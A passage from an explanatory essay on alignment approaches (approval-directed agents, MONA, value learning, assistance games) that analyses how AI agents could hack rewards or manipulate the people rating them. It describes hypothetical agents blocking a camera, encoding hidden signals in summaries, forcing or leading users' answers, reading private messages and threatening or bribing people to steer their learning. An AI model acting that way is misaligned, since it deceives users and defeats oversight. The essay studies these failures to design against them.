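The ideal approval came from a policy that already performed the task perfectly, so 99.9% is a best case. Farquhar and colleagues found that somewhat noisy approval could also work, although the agent then had to look more than one step ahead. When they started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the habit under MONA. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to hack, rather than just making the agent less likely to discover the trick.

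Heath's finding of zero hacking is weaker evidence, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most configurations only once. With more training, the agent might have learned the intended behaviour or started hacking again.

### How an agent could still manipulate its rater

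The argument about later ratings doesn't cover cases where the user rates the present action after it has affected them. Suppose the robot takes the item to the wrong address and tells the user a convincing story about why this was best. The user would have rated this plan 0.1 beforehand, but rates it 0.9 after hearing the story. A robot that predicts the later rating has a reason to tell the story.

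This is a problem for the version of Christiano's design that learns from examples. He writes that Arthur, if it is clever enough, will learn that "approval" means whatever Hugh enters afterwards, but will not try to manipulate Hugh's judgements. That is right about ratings of Arthur's later actions, but harder to accept for the action Arthur is choosing now. Christiano also says that Arthur's predictions depend on what it expects to do, since its actions affect what Hugh does later.

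The reply is to have Hugh give a proposed action its final rating before the agent carries it out, so the agent can't improve the rating by changing him afterwards. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say their method requires approval to reflect how good an action seems for the future, without anyone checking what it leads to.

In their loan experiment, reward hacking returned when this condition was not met, even though the agent was still optimising only one step at a time. The researchers gave the agent's summary to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan and used its score as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the signal.

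The *MONA* paper ranks six ways of producing approval, starting with the safest:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action is, assuming that the agent carries on.
3. The overseer leaves the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator and rates the action by the result.
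5. The agent finishes the task in the simulator, and the overseer rates the action by the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to often be the right one, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have made. A better forecaster allows more ambitious plans, but might also approve of things the overseer wouldn't. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer how the agent would get it.

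#### Persuasive proposals

Rating proposals in advance doesn't stop an agent from making a bad proposal look good. Christiano accepts that merely viewing the proposals of an agent trained on human ratings may distort a person's judgement, and notes that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker. Letting the agent explain its proposals helps the rater understand them but gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the rater. Language models trained on people's ratings already tend to tell users what they want to hear, and MONA doesn't prevent this because a model can do it in a single step.

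One of Christiano's replies is to use approval to guide the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Arthur would choose each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step, rather than search for the action that will get the highest rating. It then wouldn't look for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, since Hugh wouldn't approve of that search. Christiano thinks the most important open question about the design is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

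Another reply, from a commenter on the *MONA* post, is to help the rater by having two AI debaters argue over which of two next steps is better until a human is convinced. One debater might point out that a step only rephrases something from much earlier, or that it seems irrelevant and may contain a hidden message. The human would also choose several small steps that make sense over one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. The commenter admits that this works only if the human and the debaters together are hard to fool, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent might confuse them.

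#### Actions the rater can't assess

An approval-directed agent acts only on plans that look good to both the agent and its overseer. In chess, it makes the moves its overseer would consider good, which may not be the moves that win. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder at first but proved brilliant. Their method, MONA, would have had great difficulty learning this move, because no human overseer could have predicted its value.

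Christiano replies that the rater needs to know only as much as the agent does. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. To guide the agent's choice, Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence. Hugh can also take much longer to judge an action than Arthur took to choose it. Christiano thinks it would be acceptable for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in a few seconds. People could also use existing AI systems to help judge more capable ones, so that overseers improve along with the agents.

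This help has practical limits. An agent that learns from real ratings needs people to reflect before they rate, perhaps for a week, and Christiano leaves open whether that would inform them well enough. If the agent instead imagines a Hugh who reflects for much longer, the reflection might change what he cares about, so Christiano prefers a few hours of thought under normal conditions.

Overseers will still make mistakes. In the comments on the *MONA* post, co-author Rohin Shah discusses an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve clicking the menu instead of the booking link, but would then approve going back and clicking the right link. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. His argument depends on the error being reversible, so it is less reassuring about actions that nobody can undo.

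Imitation avoids some of these problems because the agent doesn't search for highly rated actions, but a perfect imitator does no better than the person it copies. A MONA agent can do better. Suppose each action's approval score is the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after it. The agent could always choose the expert's action, so it chooses something else only if that scores at least as well. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it therefore earns at least as much expected reward as the expert from every starting state. This guarantee covers measured reward, so its value depends on how accurate the measurement is.

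#### Predictions that generalise badly

The agent has to predict ratings for actions unlike any it has seen. Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that a system might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, using a notion of utility that differs from theirs, and then kill its users because that was the best action by its standard. Christiano replies that this would be an obviously bad prediction of what people approve of. He argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they don't want to be killed, and that many imperfect models would still lead the agent to ask the user what to do.

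Ryan Carey, commenting on the same article, accepts this for actions that resemble those people normally take, but objects that an agent searching for the highest predicted rating may find a strange action that its model rates too highly. The objection applies most directly to approval-directed agents, since an imitator that reproduces typical human actions doesn't search for the highest rating. As a precaution, Christiano suggests that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him in high-stakes situations, even if Arthur correctly predicts what he wants. Arthur will then also consult him when it wrongly believes its prediction is right.

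Training with short-sighted rewards doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent either. Farquhar and colleagues warn that training may produce an agent whose goals differ from its reward, and that such an agent might act now to commit its later selves to those goals. Actions that each look best on their own might also happen to add up to a reward hack. In January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because it reduces performance and developers could usually still detect and correct reward hacking.

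### Easy to approximate, but ad hoc

Christiano's main argument for preferences about process is that they suit agents with limited reasoning ability and memory that can only do approximate inference. The agent only has to roughly predict what a person would think of an action, without calculating the probability of every possible reward function or evaluating the whole future. Its designers also don't have to commit to a theory of rational choice, because users can disapprove of actions that follow from a bad theory.

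He also expects small errors to do limited harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly, and someone will probably notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the error. This advantage shrinks if the agent becomes good at finding actions that impress a careless rater.

The drawback, in Christiano's view, is that the approach seems ad hoc and less principled than giving the agent a fixed goal. An approval-directed agent accepts correction because its user would want it to, and the design doesn't otherwise explain why accepting correction is reasonable. Christiano acknowledges that the design also doesn't explain how an agent should reason about its own possible mistakes, and that it leaves this problem to the human overseer.

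## The second approach: a fixed goal the agent gathers evidence about

Christiano's second remedy gives the delivery robot one fixed goal, which is to do what the user wants. The robot treats what the user wants as an ordinary question of fact, like whether a bridge is open. Arbital's article calls this indirect normativity, because the designers describe the goal without specifying its content. Similarly, someone who has promised to carry out the instructions in a sealed envelope has one goal from the start and no reason to avoid opening the envelope.

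The article takes its definition from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey expected very capable reinforcement learning agents to conflict with people often, because their goal is to maximise the rewards they expect to receive, which isn't what people want. He instead proposed value learners, which can learn and maximise any reward function, provided their designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

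### The formula

Suppose an agent has history h and is considering action a. A value learner gives the action this score:

score(a) = Σ P(h′|h, a) Σ P(U|h′) U(h′)

The outer sum runs over complete histories h′, and the inner sum runs over candidate reward functions U. The terms are as follows:

- h′ is a complete history that starts with h and a and continues to the end of the period the agent plans for.
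- P(h′|h, a) is the probability that this history will occur if the agent takes action a now and goes on choosing by the same rule.
- U(h′) is how good the history is according to U.
- P(U|h′) is the probability that U is the user's reward function, given everything in h′, including observations the agent has yet to make.

The inner sum depends only on h′, so it is a fixed function that assigns a number to each complete history. The agent maximises the expected value of that function, as it would with any known goal. This goal is the same before and after a correction, so a correction doesn't threaten it. The agent would still have reason to protect its learning rule, including any mistakes in that rule.

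If the agent uses P(U|h) instead of P(U|h′), only past observations count as evidence. It then scores each history by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by its present credences. This is the weighted-average version of the simple algorithm, which takes a detour to avoid the user.

The formula leaves open where its two probabilities come from. Christiano suggests starting from a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of a sequence of observations and a reward function for the user. If both probabilities come from this distribution, and the agent's actions don't affect which reward function the user has, the score can be rearranged:

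score(a) = Σ P(U|h) Σ P(h′|U, h, a) U(h′)

Here the outer sum runs over reward functions and the inner sum over histories. For each reward function, the agent predicts what would happen if that function were the true one, then uses the same function to score the result. It averages these scores, weighted by its current credences. The simple algorithm uses the same credences, but its predictions don't depend on which reward function it is scoring with. When it scores a trip by the "home" reward function, it still expects a 40% chance that the user will say "office", although a user who wants the item at home wouldn't say that.

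### The delivery robot goes to the restaurant

The robot still has a credence of 0.6 in home and 0.4 in the office, so going straight home without hearing from the user has an expected value of 0.6.

If the robot goes to the restaurant first, there is a 0.6 chance that the user confirms home and a 0.4 chance that the user says "office". In either case, the robot becomes certain of the destination the user named and delivers there, which scores 1. Going to the restaurant first therefore has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, and the robot will give up as much as 0.4 to be corrected, the same amount that the simple algorithm would give up to avoid correction.

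The robot also discounts unreliable feedback correctly. Suppose it mishears the user one time in ten, whichever answer they give. It then delivers to the right place nine times in ten, so going to the restaurant is worth 0.9 and the robot will give up at most 0.3 to go there. If it misheard four times in ten, listening would be no better than going straight home, so it wouldn't make a detour.

### Forcing the user to say "home"

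Suppose the house is closer than the office and the robot can pressure the user into saying "home". A robot with a good human model knows that under this pressure the user says "home" whatever they want. By Bayes' rule, its credence in home after hearing the answer is

0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

The answer carries no information, so the robot's credence doesn't change. It goes home and expects 0.6, the same as if it had never met the user, minus any loss from the pressure. It would have expected 0.4 more if it had asked openly.

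Milder pressure does less damage. Suppose the robot asks a leading question, and a user who wants the office gives in and says "home" half the time. The robot hears "home" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and hears "office" only when the user wants the office.

| What the robot does | Chance of hearing "home" | Credence in home after hearing it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks openly | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
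| Asks a leading question | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Forces the answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The robot can make itself more likely to hear "home", but that answer is then weaker evidence for home. In every row, the robot's expected credence in home after the conversation is still 0.6, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

This result holds only if the user's values are fixed before the robot acts. If the robot could talk the user into wanting the item at home, it could satisfy that new preference by delivering the item there. Preferences may still change, as long as the robot doesn't cause the change. In the repeated assistance game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human can have a different preference in every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

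The human model also has to represent the robot's effect on what people say. If the robot took a forced "home" at face value, it would become certain of home and expect a reward of 1, so it would rate forcing an answer as highly as asking for one. It could then choose force because it was slightly more convenient.

*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains and asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing it. The delivery robot would not, if its goal is what the user wanted before it pressed the button and it knows what the button does. An agent told to adopt whatever reward function people endorse at the end might well press it. Dewey's formula fits both agents because it lets designers write the rule for P(U|h′) directly, without deriving it from a joint distribution.

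### Manipulation in the cooperative game

CIRL has this kind of fixed goal because the robot's payoff depends on the human's actual reward parameter θ. The robot's beliefs about θ affect its payoff only by changing what it does. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games therefore remove the incentive to deceive that training on human feedback creates, since fooling the human doesn't change the true reward function.

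On this view, a robot that manipulates the person it is learning from only makes its own evidence less informative. In the delivery example, the robot could have produced the forced answer itself by ignoring the user's honest answer and writing down "home". The forced answer is therefore a garbled version of the honest one, and garbling a signal can't help a single decision maker who uses it correctly.

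In a two-player game, the assistant can also affect what the human knows. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied games in which neither player sees everything. They define interference as taking an action that gives the human less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and on immediate reward. They found three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the human's goals might interfere.

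One reason for an assistant to hide information is to find out what the human prefers. Suppose an assistant will stock an office kitchen for a year and doesn't know whether its user prefers tea or coffee. A note says that today's tea is stale. If the user sees the note, they will take coffee whichever drink they prefer. If the assistant hides it, the user will choose by taste and the assistant will learn what to buy, though the user may get one bad cup of tea. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive to hide information can arise when the human chooses what is best at the moment. It disappears if the human plays optimally or has a separate channel for telling the assistant what they prefer.

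An assistant may also hide information to make a decision easier for a human who makes more mistakes when given all of it. And if it knows something important that it can't say directly, it may communicate this through its choice of what to let the human see. This last case only appears to contradict the theorem that free information never hurts, because some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference at the level of the assistant's whole policy. A human who knows the assistant's policy also keeps well-calibrated beliefs, although these are less certain than they could have been.

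If the assumptions hold, the claim about pollution is right about the robot's evidence, but it doesn't show that the robot will always be open with the human. In the kitchen example, interference improves the robot's evidence.

The fixed goal also doesn't rule out intrusive ways of getting accurate information. The delivery robot has no reason to force the user to say "home", but it may have a reason to force them to tell the truth. Suppose it could read the user's private messages to learn where they want the item without going to the restaurant. If the candidate reward functions cover only the delivery, reading the messages is worth 1, and the robot prefers this to any detour. If both candidates also subtract 0.5 for the intrusion, reading them is worth 0.5, which is less than going straight home. The user is therefore protected only by what the candidate reward functions include. A robot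 with preferences about process would instead consider how the user would judge reading the messages.

### What the approach costs

Arbital's article calls this approach more intuitively attractive than preferences about process, and relatively easy to implement in simple domains. Difficulties start when the agent can't calculate the probabilities its goal refers to.

#### Intractable calculations

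The delivery robot has only two hypotheses and one conversation to plan for. A realistic agent would have to consider every reward function a person might have, predict every conversation under each of them, and work out what it would believe after each one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that planning remains difficult even when each round consists of one action by the human and one by the assistant. Their efficient algorithms guarantee, in the long run, about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt.

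#### Short planning horizons

An agent can save effort by planning only N steps ahead and scoring histories by what it will believe at that point. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this brings back a form of the original fault. At the next step, the agent will again look N steps ahead, so it will work toward a later moment that its present plan ignores. The agent currently counts that work as wasted, so it would prefer its next self to look only N − 1 steps ahead, and the one after that N − 2.

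The post compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years. They plan to take out a loan that falls due after that and spend the money on pleasure. But in two years they will care about the three years that follow, and will spend their days worrying about repayment. The best plan by their present standard is to take the loan and somehow make sure that they never worry about it. Similarly, a Go program that looks a limited number of moves ahead might, if it could model itself, make weaker moves to restrict what it could do later. The agent's official goal is fixed, but the approximation it actually uses changes over time, and to the agent that looks like a change of values.

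Looking only one question ahead causes a different problem. Suppose the item could belong at any of four equally likely addresses, two in each of two buildings, and the robot can always leave it with a neighbour, which is worth 0.6. If the robot asks which building is correct, two addresses remain, so its best guess is worth 0.5 and it would still use the neighbour. The question seems worthless. Asking for the building and then the address would be worth 1, but a robot that considers one question at a time never asks the first one.

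#### Simplified models of the human

Designers can also simplify how the agent interprets people, for instance by having it assume that they act as if the robot weren't there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this can leave a person unable to correct the robot. In the paper's example, a human and a robot each have one more block to add to a stack. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

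Suppose the human wants A, but the robot gives it a credence of only 0.25. The human puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wanted A would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its credence in A rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4, so it still considers B more likely, puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot's credence in B would have risen. If the robot starts with a credence above 2/3 in B, the human has no move that leads to A.

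A robot does better if it expects the human to be teaching it. A human who wanted B and knew how the robot interprets blocks would have put one on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that with an ideally rational human, the robot can identify the goal after one move, whatever it believed before. For games where people can signal every goal without giving up any reward, their algorithm finds an optimal solution about as quickly as if the robot already knew the goal. They leave open what to do when an action narrows down the goals but leaves more than one possible.

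#### Comparing reward functions

The formula adds up scores from different reward functions, so the scale of each one affects the result. Behaviour doesn't reveal that scale, because a user who always takes the best action behaves the same whether a correct delivery is worth 1 or 10 to them. If the robot's "office" hypothesis used 10 and its "home" hypothesis used 1, going straight to the office would score 0.4 × 10 = 4 and going straight home would score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The robot would go to the office even though it thought home was more likely.

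Designers could rescale every candidate so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. The original example in effect does this, but it assumes that a correct delivery matters equally to both possible users. That is a judgement about values, which the robot can't learn by watching either user. Arbital's article briefly mentions this difficulty as one of "preference aggregation / normative uncertainty" (normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what is valuable).

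Adding a constant is harmless, however. If every outcome were worth 5 more under the "office" hypothesis, the expected value of every action would rise by the same 0.4 × 5 = 2, because no action can change the robot's expected credence in that hypothesis. This holds only for an agent that can't steer its own learning. An agent that could would have a reason to steer it toward the reward function that assigns higher values.

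### Assistance games at larger scale

In practice, researchers replace the exact calculations with learned predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. A human and an assistant can both place or break blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, but only the human sees the plan of the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each incorrect change. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

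Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and reduced the reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

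The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A neural network uses the history to predict which type of block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. The search then uses these predictions to estimate the rewards and consequences of the assistant's possible actions. The block predictions approximate P(U|h), which can't be calculated exactly over so many houses.

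| Assistant, with a simulated human | Share of house the assistant built | Human's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| Best PPO version | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

Training the assistant also requires a model of human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight such models. Those that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well, but small errors accumulated and made them build too slowly. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with search.

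Real people needed significantly fewer actions to build houses with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The experiment shows that assistance games can work with very large numbers of goals. It provides little evidence about deception, because an assistant that places blocks has few ways to manipulate anyone.

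*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to assistants built on language models. Its method, REVOIR, determines whether the assistant should ask the user a clarifying question or act on their request. For ambiguous factual questions, a language model proposes five interpretations of the request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible clarifying question and estimates how much better the assistant would do with that answer. The assistant asks only if the estimated improvement is worth the user's time.

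On a benchmark of household cooking tasks, where users have unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when given examples of other users. A model other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a case similar to the delivery robot's, in which the user can correct the assistant after it acts. With a small language model answering ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method that asked for less clarification overall when correction was possible. It included the expected correction in the value of acting, and by that measure asking first often gained nothing. Language models simulated the users in these experiments. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead,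 so it could miss questions that are useful only in combination.

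## When the rule for learning values can be steered

The delivery robot with a fixed goal gains nothing by forcing the user to say "home", because a forced answer is uninformative under its model of the human. But if designers directly specify how each answer changes the robot's goal, as Dewey's formula allows, the robot may gain by controlling which answer it gets. In September 2016, in the comments on Armstrong's post about CIRL, Christiano and Armstrong argued about whether anyone would build such a robot.

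Armstrong calls IRL and CIRL very good ideas, but he thinks that any agent whose goal depends on what it learns has a reason to manipulate its learning. If a robot models a person as perfectly rational and can predict and manipulate their behaviour, it can force them to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Armstrong doesn't think a richer set of human models would help, because the robot would steer the choice between models too. For example, someone on a transparent balcony may believe they are safe and still feel in danger. A robot that understands this can predict people better, but it can also classify the fear as knowledge, bias or preference, whichever suits its goal.

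Christiano replied that he had never seen an implementation of CIRL that would do this, and that neither of the remedies in Arbital's article had the problem.

### Cake or Death when the agent knows the answer

Armstrong agreed that designers can fix the simple algorithm by giving the agent one fixed goal made of two parts:

goal = I(home) × u(home) + I(office) × u(office)

Here u(home) and u(office) are the two reward functions. The indicators I(home) and I(office) add up to 1 and determine how much each function counts. The agent no longer judges a future delivery by its present guess. However, the designers still have to define the indicators, and the agent may be able to influence them.

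Armstrong's 2015 paper on motivated value selection uses a second version of Cake or Death to show what can go wrong. The agent again starts with even credences and can bake one cake or cause three deaths. This time it uses the correct formula, which scores each world by the credences the agent will have in that world. But it has also worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would say "cake".

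- If the agent asks, it hears "cake", values only cake and bakes one, which scores 1.
- If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 0.5, so it causes three deaths, which score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The agent doesn't ask, although the same formula favoured asking when it couldn't predict the answer.

A Bayesian agent couldn't be in this position. If it knew that the programmer would say "cake", and that this would be correct, it would already be certain that cake was the right answer and would bake one cake whether or not it asked. Armstrong's agent updates its values only when it hears the answer, so it can keep the more convenient values by not listening. He compares this to plausible deniability.

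If cake is the easier option, the agent has the opposite incentive. Suppose it can bake three cakes or cause one death. It will bake three cakes whether or not it asks, but it will count them in full if it asks, for a score of 3, and at half value if it doesn't, for a score of 1.5. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 points to hear an answer it already knows. Armstrong warns that it could sacrifice things that matter a great deal to people.

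An agent that learns by asking questions can influence the answers in many ways. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use leading or ambiguous questions. Armstrong also mentions the trolley problem, in which people tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it. An agent that generalises from simple cases could choose which version to present based on the reaction each would get. In extreme cases, it could threaten or bribe people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

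### Forcing the answer "home"

In the comments, Armstrong applied this to the delivery robot. Suppose going to the office takes more energy, the robot loses reward for using energy, and I(home) is defined as "the human says home delivery, if asked". The robot will then force the user to say "home" if it can.

He gives no numbers, but suppose the trip to the office lowers utility by 0.3 and the robot still gives home a credence of 0.6. The table compares his rule with a goal that depends on what the user wanted before the robot acted.

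| What the robot does | Goal set by what the user says | Goal set by what the user wanted beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Asks openly | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Forces the user to say "home" | 1 | 0.6 |

Under Armstrong's rule, the robot would give up to 0.12 to force the answer. Without the energy penalty, both actions would score 1, so the robot would be indifferent between them. If its goal is what the user wanted beforehand, forcing the answer loses 0.28, because the robot may then go to the wrong place.

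### When Christiano expects manipulation

Christiano urged Armstrong to write his model down formally. He predicted that it would turn out to be very strange, and that more natural models wouldn't have the problem. In a natural model, the user has preferences before the robot acts, and these preferences influence what the user says. The robot infers the preferences from the user's words, so changing the words doesn't change its goal. CIRL, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, works this way.

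Christiano also argued that a bad human model wouldn't lead to manipulation. Suppose designers wrongly assume that people always report their preferences correctly, and the AI could easily make someone say that they like death. The AI would learn from this statement only if it didn't realise that its own action had caused it. But then it wouldn't expect the action to produce the statement, so it would have no reason to take the action.

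He could think of only two ways to get the behaviour that Armstrong described:

- Designers specify directly how the agent should update on what it observes, without specifying how those observations depend on preferences.
- Designers use a model in which the user's preferences are causally downstream of the agent's actions, which means that the agent's actions can change them.

Christiano didn't think designers would do either. Armstrong replied that most value learning proposals violate the assumption that values are fixed beforehand, and that he was "pretty sure" approval-based methods do too. He didn't list the proposals, so the exchange doesn't show how common the problem is.

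Armstrong's suspicion is right about approval-based methods in which the user rates an action after it has affected them, but not about short-sighted agents whose actions get a final rating before they are carried out. It is more clearly right about AI systems trained directly on people's ratings of their output, because a rating counts as reward however the system obtained it.

Armstrong also said he hadn't seen a decent Bayesian approach to value learning. Christiano partly agreed, because he thought it was very hard to specify how observations depend on preferences. But he pointed out that Armstrong's own proposals need such a specification too. Designers have to define I(home) in terms of something the robot can observe, and Christiano didn't see how they could do this without a probabilistic model. He thought that if nobody can build a good enough model, that is a more direct objection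 to IRL than the claim about manipulation.

### Predicting with one model and inferring values with another

Armstrong gave another example in the comments, in which an AI forces heroin on a person who then confirms that they want it. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, replied with a numerical version in which the AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin. Receiving it is worth 5 to a person who likes it and −5 to one who doesn't, while not receiving it is worth 0. After the AI acts, the person says whether they like heroin, and the AI assumes that such reports are correct 80% of the time.

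The expected value of giving heroin is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1. The AI expects the report to be equally informative whatever it does, so it also has no reason to give heroin in order to learn more, and it decides not to.

This AI predicts people badly. It expects someone who has received heroin to say they like it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, although forced heroin would make almost anyone want more. Taylor guessed that Armstrong had in mind an AI with a second model, used only for prediction. In her reconstruction, the predictive model P says how the person will respond, and the other model Q says what that response implies about their values. Leaving out uncertainty about the outcome w, the AI scores an action a like this:

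score(a) = Σ P(r|a) Σ Q(U|r, a) U(w)

The outer sum runs over the person's possible responses r, and the inner sum runs over reward functions U.

The scores for this AI follow from Taylor's numbers, though she didn't calculate them. Suppose P is certain that a person who receives heroin will say they like it. Under Q, this report raises the credence that they like it to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. Giving heroin then scores 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, so the AI gives it.

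| After giving heroin, the person says | Probability with one model | Probability with a separate predictive model | Credence that the person likes it | Value of having given heroin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I like it" | 0.44 | 1 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| "I don't like it" | 0.56 | 0 | 0.14 | −3.6 |
| Expected value of giving heroin | −1 | 2.3 | | |

If the AI used one model both to predict the report and to learn from it, it would have to allow for the unfavourable report. Here, the separate predictive model rules that report out, but the AI still treats the favourable report as good evidence. With these numbers, the AI gives heroin whenever it thinks the chance of a favourable report is above about 61%, so the prediction doesn't need to be certain.

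Taylor said this design is inconsistent with the literature on IRL and CIRL, and that she knew of nobody who had advocated it. Christiano also found it odd and asked why designers who had specified Q wouldn't use it for planning as well. He added that if Q is bad, the AI will perform badly anyway, and that a second model doesn't look like a promising fix.

Armstrong's description of the two models suggests how designers might end up with both. P only predicts what people will do, so it can't be used to infer what they value. Q explains behaviour in terms of values, using assumptions about how rational, biased and well informed people are. Designers can train P on recorded behaviour and measure its errors, but they can't check Q this way because they can't observe values. An AI could therefore become very good at predicting people while its assumptions about their values remained crude. Keeping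 the models separate would still be a mistake, which designers could avoid by using one consistent model for both planning and learning.

### A perfectly rational human

Armstrong denied that Taylor had reconstructed his model. In his version, the AI assumes that the person always takes the best action, and explains the predicted behaviour by supposing that their preferences depend on circumstances. For example, it might suppose that the person likes heroin if someone forces it on them and dislikes it otherwise.

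He gave a simpler example of the same reasoning. If you threaten someone with a gun and tell them to say they are perfectly happy, a sensible model of humans implies that they are lying, but an AI that assumes people are rational concludes that they really like being threatened.

Later that month, Armstrong worked out the heroin case in a follow-up post, *Heroin model*. The AI either forces heroin on a person or leaves them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. People forced to take heroin desperately seek more, and people left alone moderately avoid it.

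A person can have any of five attitudes to heroin when forced to take it and any of five when left alone, so the AI considers 25 reward functions, one for each combination. In five of these, the attitude is the same in both circumstances. Forcing heroin on someone is worth 2 if they strongly like it when forced, −1 if they mildly dislike it and −2 if they strongly dislike it. Leaving someone alone is worth 1 if they mildly dislike heroin when left alone and 2 if they strongly dislike it.

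At first, the AI gives a credence of 0.45 to mild dislike in both circumstances and 0.45 to strong dislike in both. Even if the remaining 0.1 all goes to strong liking, forcing heroin on the person scores at most

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

and leaving them alone scores at least 1.15. The AI leaves them alone.

Suppose the AI learns how people behave before it has to choose. A rational person who disliked heroin in both circumstances would avoid it even after someone had forced it on them, so the AI rejects that hypothesis. Only one of the 25 reward functions fits how people behave in both circumstances. In that one, the person strongly likes heroin if it is forced on them and mildly dislikes it if left alone. The AI is now certain of this reward function, though its initial probability might have been tiny. Forcing heroin on the person scores 2 and leaving them alone scores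 1, so the AI forces it on them.

A better human model would account for the fact that forcing heroin on people makes them seek more of it, whatever they wanted before. The craving would then not be evidence about their preferences, while the behaviour of people left alone would still indicate mild dislike. With the same initial credences, forcing heroin would score below zero and leaving the person alone would score 1.

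More data can't correct the assumption that people are rational, because any behaviour is rational under some sufficiently complicated set of preferences. Armstrong points out that better predictions therefore make this AI behave worse. Taylor described a similar problem, in which people who like apples behave the same as people who only act as if they do because of some irrationality. Observing people in more environments can resolve some of the usual ambiguity in IRL, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a later paper that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that this isn't enough when their rationality is unknown.

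The AI also can't reject every reward function that depends on circumstances. A comment on *Heroin model* replaces the heroin with a single sock, and the person who is given it goes looking for another. The formal structure is the same, but in this case it is reasonable to conclude that having one sock makes a person want a second.

### Preferences that behaviour doesn't reveal

Taylor thought the post made Armstrong's argument much clearer, but she disagreed with its conclusion. In her comments on *Heroin model*, she pointed out that the person in the model never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour can't show how good being forced is compared with not being forced.

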